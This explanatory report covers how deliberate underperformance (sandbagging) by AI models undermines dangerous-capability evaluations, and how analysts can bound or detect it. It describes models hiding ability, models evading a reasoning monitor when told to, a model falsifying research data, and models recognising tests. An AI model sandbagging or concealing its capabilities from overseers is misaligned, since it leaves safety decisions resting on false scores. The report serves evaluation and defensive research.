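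## What if the model underperforms on purpose?

If an outside evaluator publishes every score, the developer can no longer choose which ones to report, but the scores may still be wrong. Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions on a test and deliberately gets only 50% right. The published score correctly records the test result but underestimates the model's capability. Methods for censored data can't fix this, because they treat each reported score as correct apart from random error and estimate only the scores that nobody reported.

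Sandbagging is easy to confuse with refusal and weak elicitation. Testers can usually see a refusal in the transcript and correct for it, and they can fix weak elicitation with better prompts, better tools or more time. A sandbagging model gives wrong answers that look like honest mistakes, and it may keep giving them however good the prompts are.

A model can underperform without having planned to. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that a developer could train a model to fail certain tests. The developer could also do this by accident, for example by trying to remove dangerous knowledge with a method that only suppresses it.

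### Why more tests don't settle it

Suppose a capable model would underperform on every relevant test with probability $s$. However many tests there are, it will then fall below the threshold on all of them with a probability of at least $s$. For a model without the capability, that probability can't be more than 1. Therefore

$$\frac{P(\text{all below}\mid\text{incapable})}{P(\text{all below}\mid\text{capable})}\le\frac{1}{s}$$

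If $s$ is 0.2, no number of below-threshold results can favour "incapable" over "capable" by more than 5 to 1.

Formulas based on independent errors leave out this limit. Suppose an incapable model always scores below the threshold, and a capable model that tries its best does so half the time on each test. If a capable model sandbags with probability $s = 0.2$, it scores below the threshold on each test 60% of the time (20% from sandbagging plus half of the other 80%). An analyst who treats the tests as independent will multiply the odds that the model is incapable by 1/0.6 for each below-threshold result.

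| Below-threshold results | Ratio if the tests were independent | Correct ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 13 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 165 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 27,000 | 5.0 |

The analyst has the right failure rate for each test but wrongly treats a capable model's failures as independent, when a single cause can explain all of them.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works through a similar problem with a Roman pot that came from either Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element points to the right country 70% of the time. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element, and these pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. Five positive results in a row make a British origin about 95% likely. Further positives make it less likely, because they increasingly suggest that the pot came from a workshop that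 added the element. After twenty, the probability is about 62%.

The same reversal can happen with AI tests if an incapable model sometimes passes by luck. Suppose it has a 5% chance of passing each test, while a sandbagging model never passes. The evidence for "incapable" then peaks at about 3.5 to 1 after six below-threshold results. After 32, the evidence slightly favours "capable", because an incapable model would probably have passed at least once by then.

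The limit matters most when a wrong decision would be very harmful. If a model has a 30% chance of being capable before testing, and $s$ is 0.2, no run of below-threshold verdicts can bring that chance under about 8%. In Kaur's example, release was allowed only if the odds of danger were at most 1 to 100. To meet that standard, the verdicts would have to be about 43 times as likely from an incapable model as from a capable one, which is impossible unless $s$ is below about 2.3%.

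### What happens to estimates from other tests

If a model sandbags only on dangerous-capability tests, its general test results can still show that something is wrong. They don't help if the model also sandbags on the general tests, or if earlier models sandbagged too.

In the earlier example with three types of AI model, the new model scored 0.75 on the general test and "below 0.60" on the dangerous one. Suppose it really is of the strongest type, with a dangerous ability of 0.7.

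| What the analyst does or sees | Estimated dangerous ability | Estimated chance of being above 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores sandbagging | 0.57 | 34% |
| Assumes the strongest type sandbags on the dangerous test 20% of the time | 0.60 | 51% |
| Ignores sandbagging, and the model also scores only 0.55 on the general test | 0.49 | 1% |
| Ignores sandbagging, and earlier models of the strongest type sandbagged down to 0.4 | 0.42 | 0% |

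The last row is the most troubling because the analyst used g-modelling correctly but wrongly inferred from the earlier models' results that models with high general scores are weak at the dangerous task. More data of the same kind would make the analyst more confident in this mistake.

A gap between a model's general and dangerous-capability scores can come from a real difference in skill, as with Claude Opus 5's browser attacks, so it doesn't prove sandbagging.

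### What OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that telling GPT-6 Astra to underperform lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% on 400 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. If the threshold had been 75%, for example, the model would have dropped from above it to below it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol also underperformed when told to.

OpenAI then had another AI model read the written reasoning for the questions the tested model had got wrong on purpose and look for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly all of Sol's cases but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a software-engineering test, it caught none of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which is given the whole record, caught almost none of the WMDP cases from either model, even when the model wasn't told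 to hide. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

These results show what Astra can do when instructed, but they don't show that it tends to underperform without instruction, and $s$ depends on both. Much of the earlier evidence has the same limitation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes that the paper that coined the term also instructed its model to give wrong answers. The critique describes another experiment that comes closer to showing a tendency, because the researchers gave a model a motive to underperform without telling it to. They gave it the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment. It did worse than it did without that warning, and its reasoning included the statement that it needed to underperform.

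Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo doesn't treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's tendencies either way, because at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning referred to being evaluated in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test could also recognise a dangerous-capability test and underperform on it.

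*Propensities Please* (2026) proposes a more direct way to study the tendency. The researchers give a model harmless data-analysis questions but present them as a test of whether it could falsify research, and they train it on invented documents that support this story. If the model scores lower when it believes the story, it has shown a tendency to sandbag. The researchers can measure the drop because they know how well it does on the same questions without the story. This would be better evidence about $s$ than an instructed test, though a model might treat a real weapons test differently.

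Astra's results make it hard for a developer to argue that its model can't sandbag selectively. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* could still make that argument in early 2025, when it judged models to be at best borderline capable of the necessary reasoning. A developer now has to argue that its model isn't inclined to sandbag, or that some check would expose sandbagging.

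### Training the model to do its best

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested several checks in a game where a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless they received a hidden password, which let the red team prove that they had the ability. The other three were honest, though some had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

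After 160 person-hours without training the models, the blue team had classified one of the five correctly. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". An automated analyst had flagged one honest model because its score of 49.9% was so close to half. The blue team also distrusted a model that was a padded copy of the weak model it had been using as a reference.

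The blue team then got 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct solution to a task from the test fully restored Cedar's hidden ability. This raised the blue team's total to only two of five, partly because the team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking tasks. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

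The method is worse at distinguishing sandbagging from ordinary improvement. One honest model gained 10 points on a hard science test, and Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain wasn't hidden ability. But an evaluator can estimate capability without knowing the source of the gain. The score after training is a better basis for a safety decision than the original score, and if it is wrong, it is probably too high. Training the models to stop refusing recovered nothing from either sandbagging model, so testing a version of a model without refusals doesn't protect against sandbagging.

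These results come from only two sandbagging models, both built from the same open model, on tests with clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for its own reasons. Redwood Research explains that training might fail if a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, but the model sandbags only on one of the other five. Cedar underperformed broadly, and training it on one kind of task usually helped on others, but the benefit didn't carry over when sandbagging was narrow. Training also requires someone who can recognise or demonstrate good work. For a verdict like Anthropic's on novel weapons, few people could write the demonstration, and writing it could be dangerous.

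*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports similar success without training, by adjusting a model's internal activity to match that of an honest reference model. Finding an honest reference for a real model is still an open problem.

### Breaks in the trend

A sandbagging model might also score below the trend from earlier models. Redwood Research suggests looking for such breaks, since it might be hard for a model to lower its scores while still fitting a smooth curve. But many abilities don't follow smooth curves, as Astra's jump on Sandbox Bench showed.

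A trend also won't reveal sandbagging if the earlier models sandbagged too. In OpenAI's WMDP experiment, Sol and Astra both fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. An analyst who saw only the two lower scores would find no break in the trend, and Sol's score would make Astra's look accurate.

### Odd patterns in the answers

A model that hides an ability has to choose which questions to get wrong, and the resulting pattern of errors may look unnatural. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difficulty of each question from the answers of up to 192 models. It then uses a "person-fit" statistic, which flags a model that fails easy questions while passing hard ones.

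With the cut-off set to also flag 10% of ordinary models, the statistic caught 90% of cases in which a model had changed its behaviour in only one category of question, but 35% of cases in which it had done so in every category. A model that is uniformly worse resembles an honest, weaker model. Adding a comparison with the same model's past results raised detection to between 94% and 97%, but a developer testing a new model may have no trustworthy past results. The study also used safety benchmarks and simulated sandbagging by instructing a model to be extra cautious, so a model feigning ignorance of biology may produce a different pattern of results.

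Evaluators can also ask the same question in several ways. *Same Question, Different Lies* assumes that a model that doesn't know something will be confused in much the same way each time, while one that is pretending may be inconsistent. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found that this kind of check caught 67% of sandbagging with a 5% false alarm rate.

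They also found a serious flaw in a rival method, which trains a detector on honest and deceptive text. The detector caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and deceptive text came from different models, but only 2% when all of it came from the same model. It had learned to recognise which model wrote the text. Detection rates from studies without this control may be far too high.

A check can raise the limit of $1/s$, because a sandbagging model now has to pass the check as well. If the check flags a share $r$ of sandbagging models and a share $f$ of honest ones, the most that below-threshold results plus a passed check can favour "incapable" is

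$$\frac{1-f}{s(1-r)}$$

The table applies this to the published rates, with $s$ at 0.2.

| Check | Sandbagging caught | False alarms | Limit on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5 to 1 |
| Person-fit, model underperforms throughout | 35% | 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Consistency across rephrased questions | 67% | 5% | 14 to 1 |
| Person-fit, model underperforms in one category | 90% | 10% | 45 to 1 |

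Only the last row would meet the 43-to-1 requirement from the release example, and a model could avoid that row by underperforming more broadly. But as Redwood Research points out, if a model does badly at everything, engineers will keep training it to do better. The calculation also assumes that the published rates would hold for a real sandbagging model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their experiments don't show whether the methods would catch a model trained to evade them.

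### Scores below chance

*A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes the Test of Memory Malingering, which psychologists use to detect people who pretend to have lost their memory. The person sees 50 drawings and then has to pick each one out of a pair. Someone who remembers nothing should get about 25 right by guessing. The chance of guessing 15 or fewer correctly is about 0.3%, so a person who scores that low probably recognised the drawings and deliberately avoided them.

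This sign is strong but uncommon. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues note in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (2019) that a substantial proportion of people who fake an impairment deliberately answer at random, so the test misses them.

Cacioli (2026) tested the idea in *Below-Chance Blindness* on three small language models, using ten-option questions in four subjects. When Cacioli told the models to underperform, the lowest score among the 12 combinations of model and subject was 15.6%, above the 10% expected from guessing. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, chose option E or F 58% of the time, regardless of which option was correct. When Cacioli instead asked for the answer least likely to be right, two of the models scored as low as 2.4%. Those two models could avoid correct answers, but a general instruction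 to do badly didn't make them do so.

Llama's bias toward two options would have been easy to spot, so the pattern of chosen options may be a better sign of deliberate underperformance than the score, at least in small models. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a follow-up, cautions that a more sophisticated model could imitate a normal pattern.

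Larger models that underperform on purpose have little reason to score below chance, because they only have to score just under the threshold. Astra's 68.9% on WMDP was far above what guessing would give. Its 0.0% on the protein-binding test was below chance, but this isn't evidence of sandbagging, because a below-chance score suggests sandbagging only when the model knows it has to choose exactly one answer.

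## What can be said without assuming why a result is low?

An analyst looking at a low score often can't tell whether the model lacked the ability, refused some of the questions, was poorly elicited or failed on purpose. Economists can proceed without deciding by filling in the unknown part with the worst case, then with the best case, and reporting the range between the two results. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces the history of such ranges, called bounds, in several fields. In one early case, the epidemiologist Peterson began working out bounds for the problem of competing causes of death a year after Tsiatis's proof about it.

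### Filling in the worst and the best case

The calculation in Manski (2022), *Inference with Imputed Data*, starts by splitting an average into two parts:

$$E(y)=E(y\mid\text{seen})\,P(\text{seen})+E(y\mid\text{missing})\,P(\text{missing})$$

The first part comes from the published scores, and $P(\text{missing})$ comes from the number of missing scores. Only the average of the missing scores is unknown. If every score must lie between $L$ and $U$, that average must too, so the range for the overall average is $(U-L)\times P(\text{missing})$ wide.

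In the ten-model example, six scores are missing. If the developers leave them blank, each missing score could be anything from 0 to 1, and the average for all ten models is between 0.29 and 0.89. If they report "below 0.60", the range shrinks to between 0.29 and 0.65. Adding a thousand more models wouldn't narrow the range if developers still withheld 60% of the scores.

An analyst who needs a single number can use the midpoint, 0.47. Manski points out that, in large samples, the midpoint has the smallest possible worst-case error, which here is 0.18. Half-limit substitution also gave 0.47. Minimizing the worst-case error is a better justification for that method than assuming that hidden scores are evenly spread, provided that the analyst also reports the range.

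Regression on order statistics also gives a single number, but it fills in the missing scores from an assumed curve. Manski calls this practice, known as imputation, "making stuff up". The resulting average is right only if the filled-in scores have the same average as the true ones, which can't be checked from the data. Manski quotes the US Census Bureau, which fills in missing survey answers with those of similar households, making the rare admission that it "does not know how close the imputed values are to the actual values".

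Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions but make them harder to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". The usual objection to bounds is that they are too wide. The statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, later judged its bounds too wide to be useful. Manski replies that a wide range shows how little can be concluded from the data, and that people who disagree about the assumptions can all accept it. Even a wide range is useful for a below-threshold report if all of it lies on one side of the threshold.

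### Counting refusals as successes

OpenAI publishes a range of this kind for each of its four tests for the High level in biology, counting refusals first as failures and then as successes.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra, refusals as failures | GPT-6 Astra, refusals as successes | Score threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
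| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

On three of the tests, the refusals don't affect whether Astra reaches the threshold. Its ProtocolQA score, for example, would be more than eight points below the threshold even if it had correctly answered every question it refused. On the tacit-knowledge test, the threshold falls between Astra's raw score and the score it would get if every refusal counted as correct. OpenAI uses the higher score and so counts Astra as above the threshold. This is the safer choice because the refusals come from safety training, which a determined user may find a way around.

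The two tacit-knowledge figures correspond to 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 refusals on 60 questions. Astra would reach the threshold if it could answer 10 of the 16 questions it refused.

SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. On the tacit-knowledge test, that would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. This method assumes that the model would do equally well on the questions it refused. That may be wrong, because safety training probably makes a model refuse the most sensitive questions, which could be harder or easier than the rest.

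An analyst can also make a weaker assumption. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2026) studies medical data in which some patients drop out for reasons related to their health and others for harmless reasons, such as moving house. In one example, about 21% of the outcomes are missing and the true effect of a treatment is 0.17. Without assumptions, the effect could be anywhere from −0.07 to 0.35, so the treatment could either raise or lower the risk. The paper narrows this range by assuming a limit on the share of outcomes that are missing for health-related reasons.

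Suppose Astra would do as well on 12 of the 16 questions it refused as it did on those it answered, and nothing is known about the other 4. Its score would then be between 81% and 87%, entirely above the threshold. If nothing is known about 8 of the 16, the range is 75% to 88%, which includes the threshold, so it is unclear whether Astra's score would be above or below it.

### What the refusal range leaves out

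The range holds whatever the reason for a refusal, but it accounts only for refusals. OpenAI identifies these with automated probes, so any evasive answer from Astra that the probes miss counts as wrong at both ends of the range. Weak elicitation can also lower both ends.

The range also doesn't account for chance. If ProtocolQA's 108 questions are a random sample of similar questions, the 95% upper limit on Astra's refusal-adjusted score is about 53%, just below the 54% threshold. The threshold is uncertain too, because it comes from only 19 scientists.

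Most seriously, the range leaves out wrong answers that the model gives on purpose. If an analyst covered them by assuming that the model knew the answer to every question it got wrong, the upper end would be 100% on every test, and no below-threshold result would be evidence of low capability. To get a narrower range, the analyst has to set a limit on how much ability the model might be hiding.

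### How much hidden ability would change the verdict?

Medical statisticians often can't defend any particular limit on the hidden part, so they ask how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. In 2010, a panel of the US National Research Council recommended adding an adjustable amount, delta, to the average result to represent how far the missing values depart from the usual assumption. The *Statistical analysis plan for the COMPARE trial*, a study of speech therapies, uses this method and treats the trial's result as equivocal if a plausible delta would overturn it.

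The smallest delta that changes the conclusion is called the tipping point. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, a guide to analysing patients' reports of their own health, recommends comparing the tipping point with the smallest difference that matters to patients. For an AI model, the natural comparison is with the amount of ability that models are known to hide or that better elicitation is known to reveal.

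OpenAI's instructed-sandbagging test provides one such figure. Astra's accuracy was 84.8% normally and 68.9% when OpenAI told it to underperform, so its normal accuracy was 1.23 times its sandbagged accuracy. The table applies this ratio to Astra's scores on the three current biology tests for the Critical level in which a higher score is better. The text below explains the last column, which uses the same experiment differently.

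| Test | Score and threshold | Rise needed to reach the threshold | Score times 1.23 | Score with odds times 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-therapy virus | 0.528, 0.600 | 14% | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Human protein | 0.40, 0.60 | 50% | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Bat coronaviruses | 0.45, 0.75 | 67% | 0.55 | 0.67 |

With the ratio of 1.23, the gene-therapy result crosses its threshold and the other two stay below. ProtocolQA would also cross, with its raw score rising to 50.9%, or to 54.9% if refusals count as successes. That wouldn't change how OpenAI treats Astra, which it already rates High.

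These figures are only an illustration, because a ratio from one test may not hold on another. In OpenAI's results, GPT-5.6 Sol had the same ratio of 1.23 on the multiple-choice test, but it didn't underperform at all on a software-engineering test, even when OpenAI told it to. The ratio also depends on the instruction, and a model acting for its own reasons could underperform by a different amount.

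The result also depends on how the analyst applies the drop in accuracy to the biology scores. An accuracy of 84.8% means about 5.6 right answers for every wrong one, and 68.9% means about 2.2, so sandbagging divided the odds of a right answer by about 2.5. Multiplying the odds for the biology scores by 2.5 takes the human-protein result over its threshold too. Neither calculation is clearly right, because the biology tests measure how closely predictions match laboratory data, not the share of right answers.

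There may also be less room for improvement on some tests. Sol and Astra scored almost the same on the gene-therapy test, although Astra is much more capable in many other areas. The examples each model received may not support much better predictions. It's also possible that both models held back by the same amount, though that seems less likely.

Even when the size of the hidden ability is unknown, a tipping point shows which verdicts are fragile. A 14% rise would change the gene-therapy verdict, while the coronavirus verdict would change only with a 67% rise. This method doesn't work for a score of zero, since zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. The analyst can instead start from the upper limit on the success rate that the number of attempts allows, such as 35% for Astra's seven failures on Irregular's hardest challenges.

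### Can an evaluation show an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on a model's capability, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out its best performance. Their main example is the Meta cybersecurity test on which a different method raised the score from 5% to 100%. A model might also fail every part of a dangerous task and then learn the missing skills while working on it.

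*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also concludes that current tests are generally "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes any one-time attempt at elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

But OpenAI also uses these results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Under its framework, OpenAI aims to match the best elicitation it expects from people trying to misuse the model. Several papers defend decisions of this kind. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) holds that developers can already make reasonable "inability arguments", which are arguments that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause the harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks,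 to inform release decisions.

These arguments need more than a low score. The version in *Safety Cases* (2024) requires the model to fail related tasks even after training on them, and the developer to show that this training reliably brings out the ability. The developer must also argue that its testers are about as good as users at finding ways to cause harm, and that the model will stay incapable while in use.

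The EU's code of practice takes a similar approach. It requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what potential misusers could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says developers must also quantify a safety margin that accounts for gaps and limitations in their evaluations.

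Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle rule out misuse if testers were better than attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities, so the two sides disagree about whether testers can achieve this. Testers have some advantages, such as versions of the model that don't refuse and the ability to train it further. But if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, attackers get the same advantages and can keep working for years.

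The case for a margin is therefore strongest when the concern is misuse of a model whose weights are secure, and weakest when the concern is a model acting on its own, since it might use abilities that no tester brought out. In both cases, measuring how much scores rise with better elicitation can help researchers choose the size of the margin.

### How much do scores rise with more effort?

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly. In half the runs, they also told the models whether each answer was right. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

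| Benchmark | Gain from a larger token budget | Gain from repeated submissions | Final score as a multiple of the first submission's |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 | 1.11 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 | 17.3 | 1.71 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 1.3 | 10.4 | 1.19 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 0.3 | 14.4 | 1.27 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 1.40 |

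The two kinds of gain overlap, so an analyst can't add them together. The gains from larger budgets varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. But for the two benchmarks with gains of about 12 points, a score at the usual budget understated what the models could do.

Cybersecurity is the most worrying case for anyone seeking an upper limit on a model's capability. On 71 hacking challenges, the scores of all ten models the UK AI Security Institute tested were still rising at a budget of 50 million tokens, so the test didn't show where they would level off. Newer models generally gained more from large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may miss more of each new model's ability.

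A larger token budget doesn't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but a much larger budget barely raised its success rate. The model may have been wasting its tokens.

The software around a model can matter as much as the budget. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models on a test of general assistant tasks with three scaffolds, the programs that organise a model's planning and use of tools. After Starace removed runs affected by a software fault, Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions differed by 28 points between the best and worst scaffolds. With those runs counted as failures, the difference was 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points. One scaffold also had different tools, so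 scaffold design may not explain the whole difference.

Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results didn't support this. The study also cites an earlier comparison in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a programming test with light elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation, a relative increase of 88%.

### What margin is reasonable?

The 14% rise needed on the gene-therapy test is smaller than the gain from repeated submissions on four of McFadyen and colleagues' five benchmarks. The 50% and 67% rises needed on the other two biology tests are larger than the gain on every benchmark except Humanity's Last Exam. By this standard, the margin is too small for the gene-therapy verdict and fairly good for the other two.

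The comparison is rough. McFadyen and colleagues gave models credit if any of their submissions was right, and scores on most benchmarks fell when only the first or last submission counted. Someone using a model to design a virus would usually have to do laboratory work to find out which answer was right, so repeated submissions would help less than in cybersecurity. OpenAI's biology scores may already include some of these gains, since OpenAI tried several elicitation methods.

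For a score from careful elicitation, a threshold 40% above the score seems a reasonable minimum. That margin would have covered the gains from repeated submissions on four of the five benchmarks. The Sonnet comparison suggests that for a score from light elicitation, even a threshold 80% above the score could be too close. These percentages work poorly for high scores, because a 40% increase on a score of 75% would take it above 100%. They also don't cover sandbagging, which needs a separate allowance.

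A developer can do better by measuring the gain on its own test. McFadyen and colleagues estimate how fast a score is still rising by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

$$g=\frac{\text{score at full budget}-\text{score at half budget}}{\log_{10}2}$$

The result, $g$, is the expected rise in score for a tenfold increase in budget. Suppose a model scores 0.50 with half the budget and 0.53 with all of it, and the threshold is 0.60. Then $g$ is about 0.10, so a user with ten times the budget could reach about 0.63, above the threshold, if the trend continues. If the score had risen only from 0.525 to 0.53, the projected score would be about 0.55, still below the threshold. Scores could still jump at larger budgets or with a different scaffold, so this calculation estimates a margin and doesn't prove an upper limit.

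### What a report should contain

Outsiders could do all of these calculations if developers published a few more numbers.

| What the developer reports | What outsiders can work out |
|---|---|
| The score and the score threshold | How much hidden ability would change the verdict |
| The number of questions and attempts, and how attempts count towards the score | The effect of chance, and an upper limit if the score is zero |
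| The number of refusals | The range from counting them as failures and as successes |
| The elicitation methods, and scores at several budgets | Whether the score was still rising, and how large a margin it needs |
| Earlier models' scores under the same conditions | Whether the new score fits the trend, or the test may have reached its ceiling |

Most of these already appear in the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed. Scores at several budgets take the most resources to produce, but McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting them, especially for decisions about safety. They also recommend comparing models only at matching budgets, since otherwise a new model may seem to have improved only because its developer gave it more tokens.

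Reporting the number of refusals takes almost no effort, and on Astra's tacit-knowledge test that number determined the conclusion. Reporting the score threshold takes no extra effort if the developer has already chosen one.
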